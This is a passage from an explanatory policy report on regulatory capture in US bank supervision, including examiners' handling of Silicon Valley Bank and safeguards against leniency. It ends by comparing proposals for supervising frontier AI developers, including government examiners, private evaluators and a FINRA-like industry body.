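Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out individual deals. If 20 examiners left for banks in a strict year and one of them had ignored bad loans at her future employer, the figures would still show more departures when enforcement was heavy. The sample also includes Federal Reserve staff who never examined a bank, and it covers only people who chose to post their CVs.

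In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives or directors. In the quarter after a hire, measures of the firm's risk fell significantly and the firm did more to manage risk. The change was greatest when the person came from an agency that monitors firms' financial safety. A later article, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, reports that 31% of the 994 listed firms in Shive and Forster's sample had at least one former regulator in a senior post.

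This suggests that firms wanted help managing risk more than protection for taking it. But a firm that had already decided to become safer might hire a former regulator as part of that plan. Share prices also rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to the industry, on the day firms announced a hire, according to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*. Investors may have expected better management or easier treatment from the person's old agency. These executives' careers may also not resemble those of ordinary examiners.

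Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who later moved to industry had enforced rules more strictly and handled more complex rules than colleagues who did not. The prospect of an industry job may not have made them stricter, since ambitious people may take on harder work and leave sooner. Still, if leniency were the usual way to get hired, one would expect the regulators who moved to have been more lenient than their colleagues.

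All three studies provide evidence against the idea that examiners commonly trade leniency for jobs. But none compared an examiner's grades for her future employer with a colleague's grades for the same bank. Such a test would need to cover the largest banks, which can offer the most attractive jobs.

### Whether examination makes banks safer

Three studies suggest that how often or how strictly examiners work makes a considerable difference, whereas it would make little difference if banks had completely captured them.

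Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied savings and loans in the early 1980s, when the government moved a regional supervisory office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas and most of the supervisory staff declined to move. For a time, savings and loans in that region were examined much less. The office move caused this drop, so it was unrelated to the condition of the institutions. These savings and loans took more risk than similar institutions elsewhere, and their failures cost more.

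Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), economists at the New York Fed, compared banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their own district, so a bank that ranks among the largest in a district of small banks gets more attention than an equally large bank in New York. Banks that got more attention made less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but were no less profitable and grew just as fast. The economists matched banks on measurable characteristics, but the banks may have differed in other ways.

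Granja and Leuz (2024) studied the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency with a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished it after the 2008 crisis and divided its work among stricter agencies. The banks it had supervised then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%. This increase seems at odds with the finding that banks lend less after a tough examiner downgrades them. The results may differ because a bank cuts back after an unexpectedly bad grade, whereas lasting strictness forces it to improve its management.

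Tarullo concludes that supervision has made the banking system safer. But he doubts, mainly because of the bank failures of spring 2023, that it is strong enough to correct serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the written rules.

### What examiners saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had several obvious warning signs:

- it had quadrupled in size within a few years;
- it depended heavily on technology companies and start-ups;
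- about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% for the industry;
- its share of assets in government-backed bonds was about twice that of similar banks;
- it gave up its protection against rising interest rates as rates rose; and
- it had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

The bank's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, and in 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main short-term rate by three-quarters of a percentage point at four meetings. As investment in start-ups fell that year, many of the bank's customers also withdrew money to pay their bills.

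The examiners did notice problems, according to a timeline that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave Congress in March 2023. Near the end of 2021, examiners issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity. In May 2022 they issued three more, about its board, risk management and internal audit. They lowered its Management grade that summer, but did not issue a formal finding about interest-rate risk until November. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

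According to Agarwal and colleagues, the bank had a composite rating of 3 before it failed. The 3 came from its Management rating, since every other component had a 2. Examiners had therefore rated both liquidity and sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory, although weaknesses in these two areas destroyed the bank.

Tarullo finds that the examiners concentrated almost entirely on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that the examiners seemed reassured because much of the bank's growth was in safe government-backed bonds. The government would almost certainly repay them, but the bank would lose money if it had to sell them early. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds carried at $24 billion for a loss of $1.8 billion, and the run began the next day.

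In two cases the examiners saw a problem and appear to have accepted the bank's answer. In July 2022 the bank had to show that it had enough liquidity to survive 30 days of stress, but its own test found that it did not. Its managers called the shortfall "operational" rather than real. The examiners took no action and may have accepted this explanation.

The other case was the bank's decision to change its models' assumptions instead of its practices. Tarullo writes that a "redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine." Assumptions about depositors matter in an interest-rate model because low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise. In the model, this gain offsets the losses on the bank's bonds, but it disappears if depositors leave.

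Both cases clearly show deference, but its cause is uncertain. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, whose staff supervised his bank. But Reserve Bank directors have no role in supervision, and Tarullo mentions no favor or job offer in his account of the official reviews. The examiners might have admired a fast-growing bank with famous customers, failed to understand the models, or doubted that their superiors would support them.

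Some of the delay may have come from senior officials reviewing proposed downgrades too slowly or demanding too much evidence. The FDIC was also slow to act at Signature Bank and First Republic, the other two large banks that failed that spring. A weakness shared by both agencies is a simpler explanation than three banks each capturing their own examiners.

### Expertise, careers and checklists

Tarullo accepts that capture affects some examiners but doubts that it explains most leniency. He points out that a bank that is hiring would probably prefer a rigorous examiner to a compliant one. His explanation has three parts, none of which requires the bank to influence the examiner.

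The first is limited expertise. Reading loan files is much easier than judging whether a large bank has used derivatives well to protect itself against interest-rate changes. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation, while the OCC's staff of examiners grew by only about 27%. The FDIC found that it had struggled to fill its team at Signature Bank and that some of its examiners lacked the necessary experience.

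The agencies also find it hard to keep skilled people. In the CVs that Lucca and colleagues studied, 88% of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. The most educated tended to leave soonest. Job moves may therefore weaken supervision through the loss of expertise, even if nobody goes easy on a future employer.

Examiners also fear that their superiors will overrule them. An examiner's promotions and bonuses depend on her standing in the agency, and so does her authority at the bank. If the bank's managers learn that her superiors rejected one of her criticisms, they may ignore the next one. Tarullo thinks examiners therefore avoid subjects their leaders dislike, and sometimes those on which their leaders have not yet taken a position. He infers from the inspector general's report that the Federal Reserve's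 leaders had made it harder to start formal enforcement against Silicon Valley Bank.

The third part applies even under leaders who want strict supervision. They identify industry-wide dangers and tell examiners to check for them. As they add new priorities to the old ones, the list gradually becomes a checklist. If a bank later fails for a reason not on it, an examiner who completed the checklist can show that she followed instructions.

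Suppose a team has 2,000 hours a year for one bank, and its agency has set nine priorities that take 200 hours each, which leaves 200 hours. One examiner suspects a danger that is not on the list, but investigating it would take 300 hours, so the team would have to neglect a priority. A tenth priority would use up the team's spare time. Tarullo thinks checklists also help explain why examiners can be both petty and weak, since a team may issue MRAs over minor faults in the listed areas to show its superiors that it is covering those areas.

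This explanation fits much of what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners wrote many findings about procedures but were slow to address the bank's actual exposure. A crowded checklist is a weaker explanation for how examiners handled the model assumptions, because those concerned a risk they already knew they should check. Lack of expertise or fear of being overruled would explain that better.

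Tarullo's explanation rests on case studies, his experience as a Federal Reserve governor and conversations with supervisors. Nobody has tested it on a large sample. A researcher with access to the files could check whether examiners found listed problems sooner than equally serious unlisted ones, and whether they changed their behavior soon after the agency changed its priorities.

### Which evidence favors which explanation

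The studies and cases bear differently on capture through rewards, capture through familiarity and respect, and Tarullo's account.

| Finding | Material capture | Cultural capture | Expertise and careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More regulators leave for private jobs when enforcement is heavy | Evidence against | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| States with better-trained and more experienced examiners are stricter | Little bearing | Weak evidence against | Evidence for |
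| Examiners are more permissive in booms | Possible | Possible | Possible, if leaders want more lending |
| Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank accepted its explanation of a liquidity shortfall | No known reward | Possible | Possible |
| Action was slow at three failed banks under two agencies | Weak evidence against | Possible | Evidence for |

Material capture through jobs, where examiners go easy on banks that might hire them, has the least support. Researchers have looked for this pattern in several ways and generally found the opposite. The evidence is weakest for the case that matters most, a senior examiner at a very large bank who hopes to work there.

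Cultural capture is still a serious possibility at the largest banks, where dedicated teams of examiners work with the same managers for years. The studies of ratings mostly cover smaller banks that examiners visit periodically. The Goldman Sachs recordings are the best evidence of what can happen on a dedicated team, but fear of being overruled explains the behavior they captured about as well as respect for the bank does. Only the agencies have the records needed to check whether examiners become more lenient the longer they work at one bank.

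Limited expertise and career pressure are the explanations for leniency that best fit the available evidence. Banks may still contribute to it, because the leaders who set examiners' priorities hear from bankers and politicians far more often than from anyone who wants stricter supervision. If bankers persuade those leaders to discourage certain criticisms, examiners will be lenient at every bank, even those whose managers they distrust.

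## Whether rotation, distance and several agencies reduce capture

Safeguards against capture can reduce only the leniency that capture causes. If examiners are also lenient for other reasons, some safeguards may make those worse. For example, an agency that moves its examiners to new banks every two years keeps them from growing close to managers, but also from learning how each bank works. Much of what outsiders know about these safeguards comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its audits check whether an agency has sensible procedures and follows them, but do not measure whether examiners become stricter as a result.

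### Rotation and distance

Rotation should limit cultural capture by ending an examiner's relationship with a bank before it becomes too comfortable. According to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), the Reserve Banks that supervise the largest firms replace the manager of each dedicated team every five years so that someone with "fresh eyes" reviews the firm.

When managers rotate, the agency loses knowledge. If a manager needs a year to understand a large bank, she spends a fifth of a five-year rotation learning, or half of a two-year one. That loss is serious if lack of expertise causes more leniency than friendship does. Five years may also be too long to prevent familiarity, since the supervisor Beim quoted had seen capture set in within three weeks. Researchers could test the effect of rotation directly by comparing a team's findings before and after a new manager arrives, but they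 would need confidential records.

The OCC has treated examiner rotation as a sign that it has capture under control. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the agency judged its risk of capture by only two measures, the tone of its press coverage and how much its examiners rotated. Neither shows whether examiners go easy on banks. The OCC has since added ethics problems involving departing staff to its assessment.

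Another way to weaken personal ties is to move examiners out of the bank's offices. Federal Reserve officials told GAO in 2017 that they were increasingly moving examiners out, partly to prevent cultural capture. British supervisors work from the Bank of England's offices and visit banks for meetings and reviews. In 2013 a panel that included foreign supervisors reviewed the OCC's work at large banks and questioned its practice of stationing examiners there.

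An examiner who works outside the bank will have fewer chance conversations and may be less likely to notice informal practices, such as "uncommitted" credit lines that bankers privately promise to honor. Distance does not guarantee strictness. British supervisors were not based inside Royal Bank of Scotland before 2008, and the government still had to rescue it. American studies have found that banks take less risk when supervisors give them more attention, so moving examiners out could do harm if they also spend less time on the bank.

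### Waiting periods before joining a bank

Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who led the supervision of a bank for at least two of her last 12 months in the job may not work for that bank for one year after she leaves government. The penalties include a fine of up to $250,000 and an industry ban of up to five years. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the rule, which had covered the head of each team, to include deputies and other team leaders.

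The one-year ban reduces the value of a future job without removing it. If a bank job would pay an examiner $150,000 a year more for ten years, waiting a year costs her only a tenth of the gain. She can also go straight to a competing bank. A much longer ban would be a stronger deterrent, but it might discourage skilled people from becoming examiners, which would worsen the shortage of expertise.

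GAO also found that the waiting-period rule did not cover people who led horizontal examinations, in which examiners review one practice at several banks, because these leaders were not dedicated to a single firm. Yet they might hope for jobs at any of the banks they reviewed.

For other examiners, the Federal Reserve relies on a review after they leave. If an examiner joins a firm she examined in her last 12 months, officials must check her working papers on that firm for signs of favoritism, so they need to know where she went. GAO counted 198 examiners who left the program that supervises the largest firms between 2011 and July 2016, and the records did not include the next employer for 71 of them. Eighty of the other 127 went to the financial industry, including 37 who joined one of the largest supervised firms. The figures do not show how many joined a firm they had examined.

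The Federal Reserve has since begun to record systematically where departing examiners go, though the Board's own staff need not disclose where they are going. GAO found a related weakness at the FDIC, which had no process for deciding when to review the papers of examiners leaving for banks, according to Mondaq's *GAO Recommends Enhancements to FDIC Risk Supervision*.

Waiting periods address material capture, the least supported explanation for leniency. They are still worth having if their drawbacks are small, because the studies of job moves provide the least evidence about senior examiners at very large banks, the group that waiting periods cover.

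### Comparing banks and reviewing findings centrally

A horizontal examination can expose a lenient team as well as a weak bank. Suppose seven banks assume that depositors will leave their money in place for about three years, and an eighth assumes nine. The dedicated team at the eighth bank may have grown used to its figure, but examiners looking at all eight would question it at once.

These reviews take up staff time at many banks, including well-run ones. They can also tempt examiners to make every bank copy whatever the best one does, even where another method works equally well.

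In April 2026 the Federal Reserve told staff who supervise large banks to stop conducting horizontal reviews unless the deputy director of supervision finds that a particular review's benefits outweigh its costs (Guynn and Williams 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). Examiners must judge each bank against supervisory expectations instead of the best practice in the group. They must also confidentially show the banks the results, including how the banks compare. The Federal Reserve had already set the limit on horizontal reviews in its original principles, published in November 2025, and it updated the principles again in September 2026.

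Tarullo accepts some limit if examiners were using these reviews to dictate banks' procedures, but he thinks requiring approval for every review goes further than that problem justifies. The deputy director must also estimate a review's benefits before anyone has compared the banks. In the example, nobody would know about the bank with the nine-year assumption until the review was over.

Central review is another check on a team that is friendly toward the bank it supervises. In the Federal Reserve's program for the largest banks, the dedicated team recommends a rating, but a committee of senior officials from the Board and several Reserve Banks decides it.

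The committee still depends largely on what the team tells it. An internal review in 2015 found that committee members generally received the information they needed, but the New York and Richmond teams had not documented some findings well enough. Committee review also takes time.

Tarullo thinks this program is better able than ordinary supervision to find new risks, because economists and market specialists contribute to it and examiners can raise concerns informally. But some participants told him that it had become rigid even before the recent cuts. It now covers only eight American banks, and extending it to thousands of others would require far more skilled staff than the agencies have. The FDIC has less central review. In November 2024, GAO reported that the agency had no formal process for ensuring that it consulted large-bank teams before deciding whether to escalate a problem.

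### What a second overseer adds

Giving a bank two overseers should catch more problems, provided that they do not make the same mistakes. If each misses a given problem with probability 0.3 and their errors are independent, the probability that both miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

If they always miss the same problems, the second adds nothing and the probability remains 0.3. Between these extremes it depends on the correlation between their errors, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical):

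probability that both miss it = 0.09 + 0.21 × correlation.

At a correlation of 0.5, both overseers miss the problem 19.5% of the time, more than twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. Errors are likely to be correlated if the overseers read the same files, hear the same explanations from the bank's managers or had the same training. Sharing information saves work and can help each overseer see more, but it also spreads mistakes.

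Two overseers may also become complacent. If each relies on the other and so misses 50% of problems instead of 30%, 25% of problems will get past both even when their errors are independent, which is only slightly better than the 30% that one careful overseer would miss. The bank also faces more unjustified criticism. If each overseer wrongly objects to a sound practice 10% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 19% when their errors are independent.

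The best evidence that a second supervisor helps comes from state-chartered banks where federal examiners apparently noticed problems that state examiners had missed or excused. The second review helped because federal and state examiners applied different standards.

A second supervisor can also make capture more expensive. Pierre Boyer and Jorge Ponce concluded in *Regulatory Capture and Banking Supervision Reform* (2012) that if bankers may capture supervisors, splitting supervisory powers serves the public better than concentrating them in one supervisor.

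The earlier example of hiding a finding shows one way this could work, though it is simpler than their model. Concealment was worth 10 to the bank and favors lost half their value, so a single examiner needed a reward of 5 to stay honest. If two overseers know about the finding and the public rewards whichever reports it first, a reward of 2.5 is enough, because the bank would have to give each of them a favor worth 2.5, at a total cost of 10. The advantage disappears if one favor can influence both, such as a donation to a politician who has power over both agencies.

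Having several agencies can weaken supervision if banks may choose among them. Henderson and Tung (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, argue that before the 2008 crisis this choice led agencies to compete for banks by lowering their standards. They propose an auction in which examiners would choose their banks instead.

In 2026 the Federal Reserve moved away from independent second examinations. A 1999 law requires it to rely as far as possible on other agencies' examinations of the banks that a holding company owns. Guynn and Williams told staff not to conduct their own examinations unless relying on the other agency is "not reasonably possible," for example because that agency withholds information. Wanting to examine the bank differently is not enough. The policy spares banks duplicate work, but if the Federal Reserve simply accepts the other agency's conclusions, the chance that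 both miss a problem rises back towards 0.3.

The memo also tells examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank has corrected a problem, unless the auditors are ineffective or have not checked. It tells examiners to then close the matter without waiting to see whether the correction lasts, and to issue a new finding if it does not. The auditors work for the bank, though they may know it better than any examiner does.

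### Protecting and recording disagreement

An examiner whose manager rejects her finding needs a way to reach other officials. In November 2016 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that none of the four Reserve Banks supervising the largest firms had a formal process for this. Some managers in New York forbade examiners to deal with a firm without a manager present.

The Federal Reserve introduced a procedure for divergent views in August 2017 and planned channels outside the normal chain of command. Dedicated teams also had to include a slide on disagreements in their annual presentation to the central committee, which two examiners told GAO was useful. But employees had told the inspector general that they doubted such channels would be independent of management or that anyone would act on their concerns. Beim's advice to reward employees for contradicting their managers addressed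 these doubts more directly, and three of the four Reserve Banks now evaluate managers partly on how well they encourage other views.

The OCC kept less of a record. GAO found in a 2019 audit that the agency did not require examiners to document the internal debates behind major decisions and required them to delete drafts of key documents.

GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three, but it has since carried out seven. By October 2022 the OCC required examiners to explain in writing why a proposed matter requiring attention (MRA) was not sent to the bank. This should expose some softened findings, but not those that an examiner drops before formally proposing them. Carmen Segarra's managers pressed her to change her view at that stage.

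Two recommendations remain open. The OCC refuses to track the informal suggestions that examiners make to banks, because neither banks nor examiners have to follow them up. GAO thinks tracking them would make supervision more transparent. It would also help show whether some teams use suggestions where others would issue an MRA. The OCC also objected to checking employees for conflicts of interest before assigning them to a bank, arguing that this would shift responsibility away from the employees. It later began a project to add information on conflicts to its staffing process, but the project was behind schedule in October 2024.

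The Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's six recommendations from 2017, but GAO has closed all six as implemented. The Board now has program manuals, regular reviews, a database of conflicts and a process for managing risks across the organization. Its statements on risk tolerance do not mention capture by name, although GAO accepted that they cover it as a risk to the Board's reputation.

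### Deadlines for tougher action

Examiners can find and record a problem but still do too little about it. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that examiners had identified concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018 but did not escalate them in time to prevent the banks' failures. From 2019 to 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% and Signature Bank's by 134%, compared with median growth of 33% among 19 similar banks.

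The Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable test for when to recommend an enforcement action. GAO had recommended in an earlier report that the Federal Reserve update them. The 2024 recommendation remains open because the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures in August 2026.

The FDIC acted sooner, in August 2023, when it began requiring examiners to consider tougher action if a problem is repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Under that rule, examiners would have had to consider tougher action at Signature Bank as early as 2019. But the rule would not have required them to take it, and FDIC officials told GAO that they intended to make escalation mandatory.

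A mandatory deadline leaves examiners less room for leniency, whatever its cause. It could also force them to punish a bank that is making reasonable progress on fixing a difficult problem, or make them reluctant to issue the finding that triggers the deadline. GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring early action based on warning signs such as interest-rate risk and poor management, because capital often falls too late to serve as a warning. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

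### Paying examiners for results

In *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* (2012), the law professors Frederick Tung and M. Todd Henderson argue that examiners are lenient because strictness brings them trouble and no reward. They cite Washington Mutual, a large savings bank that failed in 2008. Examiners spent more than 100,000 hours on it in its last three years, yet rated it "fundamentally sound" until six days before it failed.

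They propose bonuses that follow the market prices of a bank's bonds and shares. Examiners would hold "phantom" securities, which pay out as the real ones would without giving the government a stake in the bank. The mix would be mainly debt, because shares can reward gambles that hurt bondholders. For example, a gamble with equal odds of success and failure might raise shares by 60% and bonds by 2% if it succeeds, but cut shares by 40% and bonds by 25% if it fails.

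| Examiner's phantom holding | If the gamble succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of shares | +$30,000 | −$20,000 | +$5,000 |
| $10,000 of shares and $40,000 of bonds | +$6,800 | −$14,000 | −$3,600 |

An examiner who held only shares would gain on average from letting the bank gamble, while one who held mostly bonds would lose. Also holding some shares gives her some reason not to stop all useful lending. To discourage regulators from delaying the takeover of a failing bank, a separate bonus would depend on when they took it over.

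Tarullo raises several practical objections. Market prices do not reflect problems that investors cannot see, which are the ones examiners most need to find. Losses may come long after an examiner has moved on, and her contribution is hard to separate from those of her colleagues and superiors. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2011) made a related criticism of an earlier draft, complaining that it did not distinguish between examiners and agency policy. He asked whether examiners could have done anything in 2007, given their instructions.

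The bonus might even reward an examiner for avoiding public enforcement orders. Such an order could lower the bank's bond price, and her bonus with it, even though it would make the bank safer. Paying the bonus several years later would reduce this problem but make her own contribution even harder to identify.

### Fewer examiners and less independence

Most of these safeguards require staff. An agency that rotates examiners has to train replacements, and one that wants a second opinion has to pay for it. In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Reserve would cut its bank supervision staff by 30%. The OCC has also cut jobs, and Tarullo writes that many experienced supervisors have left the agencies.

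The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) describes the Fed's recent changes as making supervision more effective, fair and accountable by directing examiners to significant threats. A smaller staff could do better work if examiners had been wasting time on paperwork. But it would have less time to compare banks, check that banks have fixed problems, and look for dangers nobody has listed.

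The agencies' independence from politicians has weakened too. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president could remove Federal Trade Commission members only for cause. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the OCC. The Comptroller never had this protection, but a separate law forbids the Treasury secretary to intervene in the OCC's rules and enforcement cases. The Federal Reserve may be exempt, because the Court treated the Fed's history as special in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day.

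The ruling matters for capture because bankers who cannot influence an examiner may be able to influence the president, who can dismiss the head of her agency. Tarullo argues that elected politicians tend to value immediate growth more than protection from a later crisis. A president who wanted strict supervision could also use this power to impose it, and voters could hold him responsible for the results. But if the heads of several agencies answer to one president, the agencies will probably make the same mistakes more often, so a second agency will add less protection. Tarullo writes that the current heads had accepted the administration's control even before the ruling.

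### Software that raises the alarm

Tarullo doubts that modest reforms will be enough and thinks artificial intelligence may eventually help more. He suggests that the agencies build their own AI model and give it banks' financial data, confidential supervisory information and outside analysis. The model would flag unusual risks at each bank. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and record their conclusions, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed.

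This could help with the two causes of leniency he considers most important. The model could spot patterns that an overworked or inexpert team would miss. It could also flag a danger that is not on the agency's list of priorities without putting an examiner's career at risk if a superior dismissed the warning, because the warning would come from software.

He admits that the idea is speculative. A model trained on old examination files may miss the same problems the examiners missed, and if every agency used the same model, they would all tend to miss those problems. A warning is also useless if nobody follows it up. Federal Reserve staff in Washington had a simpler model that indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, and Tarullo found no public explanation of why nobody pursued it. Under his proposal, agency leaders could still reject such a warning, but an investigator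 could later see who had rejected it.

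## Who has private access to AI companies now, and who proposes more

No American agency keeps examiners at AI companies as the banking agencies do at large banks. Several writers think the government should place them there, while others would give the job to private evaluators or to a body that the industry pays for. Some companies already let outsiders study their internal records, but they do so voluntarily and have a say in what becomes public.

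### Supervision on the banking model

Peter Wills compares the supervision of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to bank supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organization GovAI. He defines supervision as a combination of two powers that he traces to banking: officials can obtain private information without opening a formal investigation, and they have discretion over how to respond to it.

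Under his plan, a law would bar a company from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it accepted supervision. The company would file regular reports on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could also read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's license.

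Wills wants to give supervisors the power to gather information now and leave most of the detailed rules for later, because many of the worst risks are still speculative and rigid rules would soon be out of date. Supervisors would also learn about models the public has never heard of. If a company built a model to help its own researchers and never sold it, a law requiring tests before public release would not apply, but a supervisor could find out what the model could do and how the staff used it.

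Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) argues that governments should supervise an industry only if supervision could work, no other kind of regulation would, and the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. He also accepts that supervisors may defer too much to companies that pay far better than the government does, and that hackers may attack supervisors to get the companies' secrets.

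A more intensive version would give each company a permanent team, like the dedicated teams at the largest banks. AI companies now concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model. But the most serious dangers may arise earlier, while a company is using an unreleased model to build the next one, and an inspector who visits once a year could miss them. A permanent team would monitor routine data and occasionally investigate one subject in depth. It would usually start with the company's own risk management, and repeat the company's safety tests only if a result looked surprising. The government could afford a team for each company because only a handful of American companies work at the frontier. The team could work off-site, except perhaps when it examined a model's inner workings, which would be too dangerous to copy and take elsewhere.

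Two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School also recommended bank supervision as the model, in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece in May 2026. *Experts Everywhere*, a hostile blog post, quotes their reasoning. The professors think banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable for a one-time approval, and that the leading AI companies call for similar treatment. Industry fees could pay for the AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could dismiss them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure. The professors count confidentiality as a strength, since banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish.

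The blogger replies that examiners did not prevent the bank failures of 2023, and that the federal government cannot protect AI secrets from Chinese spies or its own employees. The bank failures show that supervision is unreliable, but it is not useless. Several studies have found that banks take less risk when supervisors pay them more attention. The security objection is harder to dismiss, because a stolen model could do more harm than a stolen examination report.

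### Private evaluators with government backing

The government could instead send in private evaluators, organizations that specialize in testing AI models. They would investigate serious incidents and watch each company continuously, reading internal messages, checking logs and questioning executives. They could not order a company to change anything, but would report to officials, who would decide what to do.

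Supporters of this plan prefer evaluators to civil servants because evaluators already have the expertise, and the companies' safety staff know them and talk to them. Several federal agencies are competing for control of AI policy, and an evaluator could work for whichever one wins. Supporters also think putting government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

The White House could start this quickly and without new legislation by telling companies that it expects them to admit evaluators, but a later administration could drop the expectation just as quickly. The plan would also need more evaluators than now exist, since only one or two organizations can do anything close to the whole job.

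### An industry body modeled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. All of the more than 3,000 firms must belong to it, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees its rules and hears appeals.

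Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a similar body for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). His main concern was that competition gives each company a reason to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer not to, because a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers. Rules that bind every company would remove that disadvantage.

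Thomas gave a fuller design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Its examinations would be much like bank examinations. Staff would audit how a company chooses data, trains its models and monitors them after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. But the examiners would work for a private body and mainly enforce written rules. Specialists on loan from the companies would help draft those rules, and a federal agency would have to approve them. The private body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring. The agency would handle major violations and could suspend a released model or impose a large fine.

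A private body could also pay enough to hire experts. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. A staff of 200 at that rate would cost $200 million a year, less than a sixth of FINRA's budget.

His first version gave every company a seat on the board and had the companies fund the body. By July he preferred to fund it through a charge on the firms that supply computing power, and to fill the industry's seats by election, with independent members outnumbering industry members by two or three. Both changes would weaken any one company's influence.

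The two financial models also differ in their exposure to politics. Thomas argues that the Supreme Court's June ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president control any federal supervisor. Thomas's model therefore relies on a private board whose members only the board could remove. The Wharton professors accept presidential control of the leaders and rely on protection for the staff.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that bodies like FINRA can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The plan also raises a constitutional question, because courts limit how much regulatory power Congress can give to a private body. Law professor Kevin Frazier has written a paper on whether an AI version of FINRA would survive a challenge, according to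 Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Thomas would meet the objection by requiring the government to approve every rule.

Google adopted the idea in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in July that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. On July 20, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a regulator, which would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or which tests it would run. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) suggested that the industry and the administration could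 soon agree on a regulator of this kind. The administration does not appear to have adopted the plan since.

The proposals differ in who would inspect the companies and what the inspectors could do.

| Approach | Who inspects | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Government supervision, as Wills proposes | Public officials | Demand information, delay releases, revoke licenses |
| Evaluators with government backing | Private specialists | Investigate and report to officials, who decide what to do |
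| Industry body, as Thomas proposes | Staff of a private body under a federal agency | Enforce written rules with lighter penalties, leaving suspensions and large fines to the agency |
| Voluntary access, which exists now | Evaluators whom the company admits | Publish conclusions, usually after the company has removed secrets |

### What American governments can see now

Federal access is voluntary, at least formally. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order expressly avoids requiring a license.

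Events that month made the framework look less voluntary. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its latest model. Claims Journal reports that both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems it had found. After this, a company may hesitate to refuse a request for early access, even if it has the legal right to.

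Outsiders know little about how the framework operates. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it. Bank supervision is more open in one respect, since anyone can read the definitions examiners use to set a bank's rating and the regulations that keep that rating secret.

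States have imposed firmer duties. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reports are confidential, although both states require developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage serious risks. Officials learn of a problem through an incident report only after it has happened, and only if the company recognizes it as one.

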